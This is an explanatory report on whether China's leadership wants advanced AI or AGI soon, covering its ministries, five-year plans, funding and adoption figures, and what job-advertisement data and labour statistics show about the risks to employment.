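# Would China's leadership want advanced AI soon, given the risks to jobs and stability?

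## What does it mean to say that China's leadership wants advanced AI?

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since July 2017, when the State Council, in effect the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to become a global leader in the field by 2030. They see AI as a source of economic growth and of industrial and military strength. But AI can also do work that people are now paid to do, and the ruling Communist Party's standing with the public depends in good part on widespread employment and rising incomes. "Wanting advanced AI" can therefore mean several things, and the leadership may want some of them much more than others.

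Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, described it on a 2025 Center for Humane Technology podcast as AI with human-level intelligence. Superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Frontier capability is whatever the world's strongest models can do at a given time, so a country can be at the frontier without having AGI. It can also fall behind because another country's models improve, as China did when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

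Diffusion is the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs or new hiring because AI or robots do the work.

### Building, spreading and replacing

Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model that answers customers' telephone calls as well as an experienced clerk. The state may value that advance because a model that good with language may also write software or sift intelligence reports. Diffusion begins when banks and telecoms companies install the model. Suppose it handles half the calls at a company with 1,000 clerks. The manager could keep all 1,000 and answer every call immediately, stop hiring and let the staff shrink to 500 as people leave, or dismiss 500 people next month. Displacement covers both the dismissals and the hiring that never happens. The missing hires are harder to see because they affect young people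 who never had the job.

A government can want its labs to build advanced AI, and even want every bank to use it, while pressing managers to keep their clerks. But much of the saving comes from paying for fewer hours of work per call, so a company that keeps everyone gives up part of the gain unless it finds more for them to do. This makes it harder to separate using AI from replacing workers than to separate building AI from using it.

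Chinese law already treats building a model differently from releasing it. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate systems that produce text, images or video, but only where a provider offers them to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover a company or institute that develops such a model and uses it only internally.

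### Who decides

On paper, China's top authorities are Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Party officials. The State Council turns their decisions into government programmes, such as AI Plus, its August 2025 plan to put AI into most of the economy. Ministries and local governments then carry out these programmes. Nobody below the top leaders can formally judge them, and they are responsible for growth, order and the survival of Party rule all at once.

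Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told the Center for Humane Technology that the biggest misconception among Americans is that Xi dictates the details. He said senior leaders can stop anything they know about and oppose, but they have no opinion on most technical questions, and ideas reach them from below. He gave the example of deepfake regulation. While officials were debating how to control deepfakes, Tencent, a technology company with large investments in entertainment and games, began publishing reports that called the technology "deep synthesis", a blander name. That name ended up in the title of the regulation.

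Each ministry has its own responsibilities to protect, which Sheehan outlined in *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, for the newsletter aiproem. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which grew out of the old state-planning apparatus, is responsible for the economy as a whole and distributes money, some of it for computing projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology promotes research, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes its use in industry. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (MOHRSS) is responsible for employment and oversees the bodies that mediate disputes over dismissals. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) dates from 2014, when the leadership wanted firmer political control of the internet. It deals with chatbots that give forbidden answers about Tiananmen, and a laid-off worker's complaint would become its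 concern if it went viral.

Local officials have career reasons to promote AI. Tristan Harris, the podcast's host, recalled Sheehan comparing the Party to a big human-resources department that sets national goals and then reviews officials in each province and city against them. In AI, those reviews reward application. Liaoning province promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. A district of Guangzhou opened an AI development bureau in December 2025 to coordinate projects and attract companies, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*. An official who opens such a bureau earns credit for it regardless of what the Politburo thinks about AGI.

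Private laboratories build most of China's AI models. Their customers and investors judge them on products and profit, while regulators judge them on compliance. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private firms, though state support has helped. Some founders want more than profit. Sheehan describes the founder of DeepSeek, whose R1 model put China near the frontier in January 2025, as a believer in AGI who ties its arrival to computing power, much as OpenAI's Sam Altman does. These companies are also not simply arms of the state. Entrepreneurs have told Sheehan that they avoid government investment where they can, and he has heard fears that a founder who loses public money could end up in jail.

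### How the planners came to coordinate AI

The lead role in China's AI policy has changed hands twice since 2017. The science ministry did most to draft and push the 2017 plan. From 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China took over and issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. ChatGPT then came out when the Chinese economy was weak and American chip restrictions had just begun. According to Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, top leaders concluded that they could not leave AI mainly to a content regulator, and in 2023 or 2024, probably in the second half of 2023, they put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating all AI policy.

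Sheehan tells readers to take this account with "several grains of salt", though he told aiproem that he feels fairly confident about the shift itself. He does not know how the coordination works, but guesses that one of the NDRC's leaders chairs a small committee of ministries. The NDRC may instead coordinate alone. Sheehan considers it purely a rumour that the vice-premier He Lifeng became personally worried about AI and jobs.

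The published record fits the outline. The CAC alone issued the draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, but seven bodies signed the final text that July, with the CAC first and the NDRC second. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which Sheehan co-wrote, treats the order of signatures as a partial measure of a ministry's influence. The NDRC's second place may partly reflect protocol, though, because the ministries listed after it appear in the same order in a CAC document of 2021. A better clue is that the NDRC signed at all, since it appears nowhere in the list of notable AI governance documents from 2017 to April 2023 in Sheehan (2023), *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. The NDRC still speaks publicly on AI policy. Tang (2026), in *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, reports on a press conference at which its spokesperson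 covered computing power, models, data, the planned AI law and the monitoring of risks.

The change matters for jobs because the NDRC plans the economy, so it has to think about unemployment. The CAC could regulate AI for years without having to think much about it.

### Reading a closed leadership

The Politburo deliberates in secret, so outsiders have to infer what it wants from what its members say and do. The evidence, from weakest to strongest, is speeches, plans, rules, spending, and choices in which leaders give up something else they value.

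Giving up resources for AGI is stronger evidence that leaders want it soon than praising AI is, because leaders who don't want it will often praise AI but seldom make such sacrifices. Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the leadership wants AGI soon. Leaders who want it would praise AI in speeches with a probability of perhaps 0.95, and leaders who only want better factories would do so with a probability of perhaps 0.8. Hearing such a speech raises the observer's estimate to about 54%. Now suppose the leaders instead take scarce chips away from hospitals and car makers and give them to one laboratory. If leaders who want AGI soon would do that with a probability of 0.6, and the others with a probability of 0.1, the observer's estimate rises from 50% to about 86%.

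Plans are slightly stronger evidence of what the leadership wants than speeches are, because lower-level officials take their targets from plans. How much stronger depends on the plan. In mid-2025, before the State Council published its detailed document on AI Plus, the Carnegie Endowment described the initiative as closer to a "policy meme" than to a policy that assigned duties to each ministry.

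Rules are useful evidence of what the leadership wants because they bind companies. They are especially useful when they can be compared with an earlier draft. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng compare the April 2023 draft with the final text. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was authentic, accurate, objective and diverse, which is practically impossible with text from the internet. The final version requires them only to take effective measures to improve the data on these points. The regulators also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. After companies and scholars objected, the regulators gave up control they had just asked for, so the revision is better evidence of a wish to develop AI than any speech from that summer.

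Spending is even stronger evidence, because a yuan or a chip that goes to one project cannot go to another. But it is easy to misread, because totals for "Chinese AI spending" mix central funds with local and private ones, and a city may spend to impress Beijing. The purpose of the spending can also be unclear. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* describes a new company whose task is to pool data across regions and industries and commercialise it. That data could be used to train a frontier model or to run a textile mill's ordering system.

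The scarcest resource is compute, the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run models, since US export controls restrict what China can buy. Sheehan built an argument on this scarcity for the Center for Humane Technology. Even if China had five million leading chips, which is probably more than it has, a leadership set on a crash programme for AGI would be unlikely to tell officials all over the country to use up chips on health care and manufacturing, as China's leadership has done. The inference is reasonable, but Sheehan acknowledges that outsiders don't know how many chips such a programme would need, and he does not rule out a hidden stockpile somewhere in western China. In the summer of 2026, the NDRC announced that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors had gone into operation. A cluster that size could train one very large model or serve thousands of ordinary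 applications, so what it shows about the leadership's aims depends on who gets to use it.

Even when leaders give up a lot for a goal, their choice shows only what they preferred in the circumstances they faced. Between 2020 and 2022, China's leaders halted the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. They clearly valued control more than the growth they were giving up. But the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. When growth fell to 3.1% in 2022 and ChatGPT showed that China was still behind, the same leaders relaxed their control. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes this as a cycle in which leaders favor control when they are confident and growth when they are anxious.

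### "Development and security"

Officially, China gives equal weight to development and security. Xi presented an early version of this position at the first meeting of the National Security Commission in April 2014, where he said that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development (Xi 2014, *A Holistic View of National Security*).

At the time this was a move towards security. Since Deng Xiaoping's southern tour in 1992, the Party had followed the slogan that development is the fixed principle, so raising anything to the same level meant demoting growth. The rest of the government accepted the change slowly, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State*. Many State Council officials and the drafters of the 2016 five-year plan kept to the old language.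 The new phrase first got its own section in a five-year plan in 2021. A few months earlier Chen Wenqing, then the minister of state security, had promoted it in the *People's Daily*, comparing development and security to the two wheels of a cart. His own bureaucracy stood to gain from it, since security officials would now have a say in economic planning.

Two years later, regulators used nearly the same words for the opposite purpose, to give companies more room after three years of crackdown. Article 3 of the 2023 rules on generative AI commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security". Sun and Zeng count it among three pro-business articles that the regulators added after the April draft. Sheehan, who calls his knowledge of the phrase's history cursory, reads it the same way.

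A slogan like this is weak evidence of how much AI the leadership wants. Officials in a Leninist party often fight over policy by fighting over phrases, so it is more informative to look at which officials adopt the slogan and what they were saying before. The slogan also leaves open what to do about jobs. Xi's 2014 list of the fields that make up national security included society as well as science and technology, so unrest after mass layoffs would count as a security problem, and so would dependence on American models. An official can use the same slogan to argue for building AI faster and for letting it replace workers more slowly.

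## What have China's leaders said and funded?

Since 2017, China's leaders have set increasingly detailed targets for using AI. They have mentioned AGI only occasionally, and their main plans give no date for it. Specialists disagree about whether AGI is the real goal behind those targets or one research topic among many.

### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo's mention of AGI

The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's output by those dates, which the ChinAI Archive lists as 150 billion yuan, 400 billion yuan and more than 1 trillion yuan. These targets cover what companies produce and don't commit the state to any spending. A mayor could meet his share by attracting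 a company that makes face-recognition cameras.

The industry passed its 2030 target years early. *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), an outlook in China Electronics News, cites industry-ministry data that put the industry above 900 billion yuan in September 2025, with more than 5,300 companies. By October 2026 it had more than 1.2 trillion yuan and 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). Officials may have widened the definition of the "core" industry since 2017. Even so, China met the sales target, the one local officials could most easily measure, without AGI.

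At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi called AI "a key strategic lever" in technological competition and urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The article acknowledges that he did not use the term AGI.

The Politburo mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In one sentence of the official summary of a meeting mainly about the economy, the leaders asked officials to attach importance to developing AGI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The sentence didn't mention a ministry, a sum of money or a deadline.

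Local governments made more detailed plans. In May 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data and fund research on large models, with the stated aim of "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for "general AI" and held a national competition with more than 300 project teams, some of which could win provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia's competition drew over 120 companies. The Jamestown Foundation sees these programmes as part of AGI's shift from a distant hope to an explicit policy goal. But both contests were officially for the "innovation application" of general AI, which suggests that provincial officials meant large models that local companies could use.

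The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either a machine with human-level abilities or a model that does many different jobs, because *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". Jamestown found the term in a passage of the 2017 plan on "mathematical models and theory", and concluded that AGI had been a research target from the start. A participant in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, preferred the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence". *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls the March 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, but that is wrong if the 2017 passage counts as a mention.

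The 2026 use of the term is better evidence than the 2017 use. In 2017 the term described a branch of theory, and no company had a product like ChatGPT. By 2026 everyone drafting Chinese AI policy knew what American laboratories meant by AGI, and Xinhua's English report on the draft plan, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), used the words "artificial general intelligence".

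### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. These sessions are half-day meetings on a topic that Xi chooses. In its headline on this one, the state broadcaster called on the country to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Xi told officials to use intellectual property rights, tax and fiscal incentives, government procurement, access to state facilities and finance for technology companies. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes parts of his remarks, and those parts give no amounts for these measures.

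The State Council set out the AI Plus programme that August, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for "new-generation intelligent terminals", AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and similar applications to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local governments have begun to copy the target. Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% figure for 2030 and adds a local target, a core "intelligent economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan. These targets give Chongqing officials a reason to promote AI in offices, shops and clinics, but a breakthrough towards AGI that a local laboratory kept to itself would not help meet either one.

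The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature passed in March 2026, gave AI even more prominence. AI appears 52 times in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to economist Martin Chorzempa in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a specialist forum from Stanford University's DigiChina. The drafters also promised "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

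The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, mentions AGI in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. It encourages innovation in AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next sentence calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop together, with valuable applications driving improvements to the models. A separate list of frontier science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under neuroscience. The list's AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design, interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers), data and security, but does not mention general intelligence.

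The commitments on computing are more concrete. The central government will study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" clusters, buy computing services, encourage leasing and reduce the cost of computing for small and medium-sized companies. None of these commitments has a stated budget. The central government also told local governments to build data centres in a more orderly way. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China reads this as an attempt to stop officials from spending money on centres that nobody needs.

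Johanna Costigan, who writes on Chinese technology policy, points out that AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year. She infers that leaders regard AGI as a worthwhile subject for researchers and a longer-term goal. The work report's tasks include the large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors, but none requires progress on AGI.

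### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and said it is moving from the digital world into the physical one (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Conference officials used similar language, and China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) quoted a description of AI as "a key variable" for economic growth.

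Xi did not mention AGI, although he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines". He said AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control, and that governments should keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin research institute, called this his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati warned that "control" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology, so Xi may not share the concerns of Western safety researchers.

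Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Chinese leaders used to mention safety late in their speeches or in a brief list, but that Xi now gave it a prominent place. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern. If she is right, Xi's warning is indirect evidence that the leadership takes advanced AI more seriously than it did in 2023, but not that he wants AGI sooner.

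His firm promises were small and concerned the use of AI abroad. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, open AI application centres with six international groupings and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system.

### Is adoption a route to AGI?

The Jamestown article, published in autumn 2025, makes the fullest case that AGI is central to Chinese policy. It describes a strategy in which using AI across the economy and doing frontier research are inseparable. Using AI widely brings in revenue and public support, while frontier research gives China models that no foreign government can withhold and may eventually lead to AGI. The two are supposed to help each other, since companies that use AI generate data and income for research, and research gives them better models. The state builds computing centres, funds research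 and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products.

Some official documents fit this description well. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to plan general and industry-specific models together and to use large models throughout manufacturing. The article goes further on AI Plus, concluding that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" because the programme promotes agents and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). But the State Council's percentages count agents that do things like book train tickets, which are far less capable than a machine that can do most intellectual work.

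In *Wuhan's AI Development*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) argue that state-funded researchers in Wuhan expect AGI to come from the adoption of AI. American laboratories have mostly trained models on large, fixed collections of text and images. The Wuhan researchers want to place AI in factories, services and simulated cities, where it can act, observe the results and learn, an approach they call embodiment. Each company that installs the system would then give it more real-world experience to learn from. An outsider who saw only a city automating its factories would not realize that the work was also meant to produce AGI.

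In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for what they called "autonomously controllable AGI". Their main product is Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and other data and reportedly has 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. A Peking University institute followed in November 2022. It is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people in which officials could test a policy before introducing it. The institute's chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, included such simulations in its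 guide for AGI research.

The Chinese state pays for work that its recipients call AGI research, but the computing capacity reported for Wuhan is shared among many users. The city's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, up from 100 when it opened (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). An Nvidia H100, a chip American laboratories have used since 2023, performs roughly one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the Wuhan figure refers to the same arithmetic, the centre's theoretical capacity equals that of about 400 H100s, and some 300 companies were sharing it. Hannas and colleagues also cite a projection of 30 exaflops, or 30,000 petaflops, for the whole city in 2025, but that total combines separate centres whose other customers include genetics companies and universities.

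AI developers would need less computing power if learning from the real world turned out to be far more efficient than learning from text. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". Nobody has shown that his approach leads to AGI, and a researcher seeking money from a city has a strong incentive to promise both smarter machines and smoother traffic. The Wuhan programme is therefore good evidence that the state is backing more than one possible route to AGI, but weak evidence that the Politburo has made AGI its priority.

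### The case that adoption comes first

Rinehart argued in May 2025 that Chinese officials care much more about putting AI to use quickly than about AGI. He cited the April study session and the 2024 annual meeting of China's legislature, where most delegates saw AGI as remote from the country's economic reality, though some had called for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, has also stressed applications over AGI. Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, contrasted Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI with China's interest in using existing tools.

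Delegates to the legislature don't set national strategy, so their change of mood shows little about the Politburo. The study session is better evidence, but Rinehart and Jamestown each quote the parts that support their own view. Rinehart's extracts are about industry, data, procurement and international cooperation. Jamestown quotes Xi's call for advances in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and his wish to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. Xi wanted both applications and an end to China's dependence on foreign technology. Ending that dependence requires research whether or not AGI is the goal.

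The documents published after Rinehart wrote mostly support him. AI Plus has numerical targets for adoption and none for AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* found that the new five-year plan gives priority to broad deployment instead of concentrating only on the frontier. In August 2026, China Electronics News, a Chinese trade newspaper close to the industry, similarly wrote that the core of expanding AI Plus is to be "application-oriented". The newspaper also admitted that China was still catching up in some technologies and short of computing power, so the emphasis on applications may partly reflect what Chinese companies can do.

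Adopting AI and pursuing AGI compete only for scarce resources, though Rinehart's subtitle, "adoption over AGI", makes them sound like rivals. The same model can answer a bank's customers and help a researcher build its successor. Drafters and ministries negotiate the wording of five-year plans at length, so the plan's sentence on AGI is hard to explain if the leadership has no interest in it. More likely, leaders want China to be able to move quickly if AGI proves feasible.

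### Where the money goes

Sheehan's argument about scarce chips also applies to money. A leadership that put AGI first would concentrate its funding on a few laboratories. China publishes no total for state spending on AI, let alone on AGI, so any check on whether it is doing this has to rely on partial figures.

China's research and development spending reached 2.8% of an economy of more than 140 trillion yuan, or roughly 3.9 trillion yuan a year, but that total is of little use for judging support for advanced AI because it includes private spending and everything from vaccines to submarines. Bank lending is slightly more informative. Loans to small and medium-sized technology companies reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and some large banks were aiming to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute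 in the DigiChina forum. Lending to thousands of small companies can build an industry, but it is poorly suited to financing one enormous training run.

In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. A month later Alibaba alone committed to a much larger sum, saying it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The state fund can also spread its money over many companies and years. A government that wanted AGI urgently could afford much more, although it might see little need to fund what Alibaba was already buying.

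Much of the support makes Chinese hardware cheaper to use. Charles Sun of Yale told DigiChina that the finance ministry had proposed that officials treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when comparing bids for government contracts, so a Chinese system priced at 100 million yuan would compete as if it cost 80 million. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power bills by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. These policies help any company that trains or runs a model on Chinese chips, whatever the model is for.

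The national computing network points more clearly towards diffusion. Schaefer describes it as a way to pool computing capacity from across the country and send work to data centres with idle machines. This suits thousands of ordinary users better than it suits training a frontier model, which requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly and works best when they are close together. The ultra-large clusters in the five-year plan would be suitable for frontier training, and the NDRC's 100,000-processor cluster may be an early example.

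On this evidence, most identifiable state support goes to chips, power, data and computing centres, which both AGI and ordinary applications need. A smaller part goes to research openly labelled as AGI. Officials' performance targets are for adoption. The claim that Beijing pursues AGI and adoption as a single plan is hard to test, because almost any use of AI, such as a factory installing a chatbot, could count as part of the plan. The view that Beijing puts adoption first makes a clearer prediction, that AGI would lose when the two compete for the same chips or the same official's attention. So far, the targets and budgets fit this view better.

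### What the laboratories want

China's leading AI companies often state more ambitious goals than those in the government's official plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he hopes to create AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it benefits from forecasts that the world will need far more of it. Wu also said that month that he wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become an "Android for the AI era", the standard software on which other companies build their products.

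Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory with roots in Tsinghua University, also presents itself as working towards AGI, but its dealings with the state have been more practical. It adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the government had finished the five-year plan, because public-sector customers had in effect required compatibility with Chinese hardware. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist in December 2025. The appointment shows an interest in frontier models, but Tencent could use better models in its games and advertising without ever reaching AGI.

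In 2026 some Chinese developers began to talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of the phone maker Xiaomi's MiMo models, spoke to an audience that included policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event in Beijing. She predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year and said that developers had begun to see a workable path to it (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, South China Morning Post).

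An invitation to speak shows that officials tolerate such ambitions, though not that they endorse them. Costigan thinks Chinese companies know they may talk about AGI, but not as the single purpose of the country's AI development. The state also pays the companies, mostly through purchases and subsidies. Sun stresses that it does not direct them to build particular models. It makes some choices cheaper, and companies adjust before anyone orders them to. Alibaba, for instance, has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and serves more than 400 clients from clusters that use domestic chips.

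This arrangement carries little risk for the leadership. If Wu or Liang succeeds, China will have AGI under its regulators' jurisdiction. If they fail, their investors will bear much of the loss, and the country will still have better models for its banks and factories. There is less evidence that the leaders share the laboratories' more radical aims. Xi wants a "trusted tool" under permanent human control, which is hard to reconcile with a system that designs its own successors. Schaefer expects Xi's Shanghai speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

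### Why the adoption figures disagree

Official figures for AI adoption vary widely. Xinhua reported in October 2026 that the rate "across key industries" had passed 80%. The official figure for larger manufacturers, generally those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, is just over 30%.

Both figures can be true because they describe different groups. For example, if 85 of 100 banks, telecoms operators and software companies used AI, along with 300 of 1,000 manufacturers, the rates would be 85% and 30%. The combined rate would be only 35% because there are so many more manufacturers. Xinhua did not say which industries counted as key or whether the percentage referred to companies, industries or something else.

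The definition of use matters just as much. A textile company might count as an adopter as soon as one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, or only once AI schedules its looms. Other data suggest much of the adoption behind the higher figure is shallow. According to Schaefer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, put China's cloud utilisation at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Companies can run AI on their own machines, and many state-owned ones prefer to, but a small company without cloud services will struggle to use a large model for much of its work.

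The AI Plus targets measure something different from the 80% figure, so that figure doesn't mean China has already met its 70% target for 2027. The five-year plan lists AI smartphones and computers among the next generation of intelligent terminals, so part of the progress towards the 90% target could come from people replacing their phones. None of these rates shows how many hours of human work AI has taken over, and local officials with a 90% target have little reason to choose a definition that would show this.

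## How many jobs could rapid automation remove in China?

Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs AI has removed in China. Employers are advertising fewer of the jobs AI does best, but a property slump and cautious consumers have held back hiring over the same years. In future, retirements could offset AI losses of up to roughly 1% of urban jobs a year, and perhaps less. Losses of 3% a year would leave millions more people without work every year.

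### A labour market that was already weak

At the end of 2025, China had 725.04 million workers, 475.35 million of them in cities and towns, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% that year. The government also reported 12.67 million new urban jobs, above its target of 12 million (Li Lei, *New policies seek to boost employment*, 2026).

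The government announced 12.67 million new jobs, but the number of people in urban work grew by only 1.90 million, according to TrendForce's *China* (2026). Most of the new jobs made up for people who had retired, lost their jobs or left the cities, although the two figures may also differ in what they count.

China created about 21 million net new jobs between 2020 and 2024, less than half as many as in the previous five years. The World Bank's *Unlocking Consumption to Sustain Growth in China* (2025) found that job growth had slowed in construction and services, while industry had added more jobs than in the past.

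Young people have had the most trouble finding work. Urban unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached a record 21.3% in mid-2023, and the statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure. In December 2023 it switched to a method that leaves out students, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). The old method could count a student looking for part-time work as unemployed, so the 21.3% is not directly comparable with later figures.

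On the new measure, youth unemployment peaked at 18.9% in August 2025 and returned to that level in August 2026. It had fallen to 17.2% by October 2026, according to UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). The rate rises every summer when graduates start looking for work, so the same month in different years is the best comparison. September's rate was 18.0% in 2026, up from 17.7% a year earlier, according to UDN's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026). Unemployment among people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9% in both months. Universities expected a record 12.7 million graduates in 2026, up from 12.22 million in 2025.

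Gig work helps keep China's unemployment rate low. A laid-off clerk who starts driving for a ride-hailing app counts as employed, even if she works longer hours for less money. China has about 200 million gig workers, according to *China on AI Job Loss*, an article by Stephen G. in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The number of people receiving unemployment benefits reflects some of the strain that the unemployment rate misses. From 2015 to 2019, about 2.2 to 2.3 million people were receiving benefits at the end of each year. That number has since more than doubled, while the unemployment rate has barely risen, according to *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, from CEIBS, a Shanghai business school.

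Stephen G. also repeats a claim, attributed to RAND, that hundreds of millions of rural workers have become unemployed. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official data. China had 301 million migrant workers in 2025, slightly more than in 2024, and unemployment among rural migrants in the cities was 4.8% in October 2026. The urban rate misses people who gave up and went back to their villages, but an enormous number of people would have to have done so for the claim to be true.

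### What job advertisements show

Most of the evidence on AI itself comes from online job advertisements. Zhang Dandan and other economists at Peking University analysed more than a million ads from 2018 to 2024 to see which occupations were most exposed to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1.

The team's technical note (2025), written with the recruitment platform Zhaopin, explains a revised version of the method. The researchers use about 200,000 Zhaopin job advertisements from each year. A language model extracts the tasks from each advertisement, and software matches every task to the most similar entry in an American government list of 19,265 work tasks. A language model also rates each entry on the list, mainly by whether AI could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Translating a letter meets this standard, but repairing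 a machine by hand doesn't. The researchers average the ratings across the tasks in each advertisement, giving more weight to important tasks, then average the advertisements to get a score for each occupation.

In 2024, editing and translation scored 0.89. Human resources, administration, finance and law together scored 0.68, Li Shangyi (2025) reported in China Daily. Job advertisements fell more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher scores. Accounting, editing, sales and programming had some of the larger falls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi's AI ambitions collide with China's fragile employment market*.

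These scores measure time saved, not jobs lost. An accountant who closes the books in half the time might take on twice as many clients. Zhaopin's advertisements also come disproportionately from cities and from better-paid jobs for young, educated people, so they are weak evidence about work on farms or building sites. Zhaopin also changed its job categories in 2023, just as Chinese companies were starting to use language models, and the team warns that this change alone could make an occupation's score jump that year.

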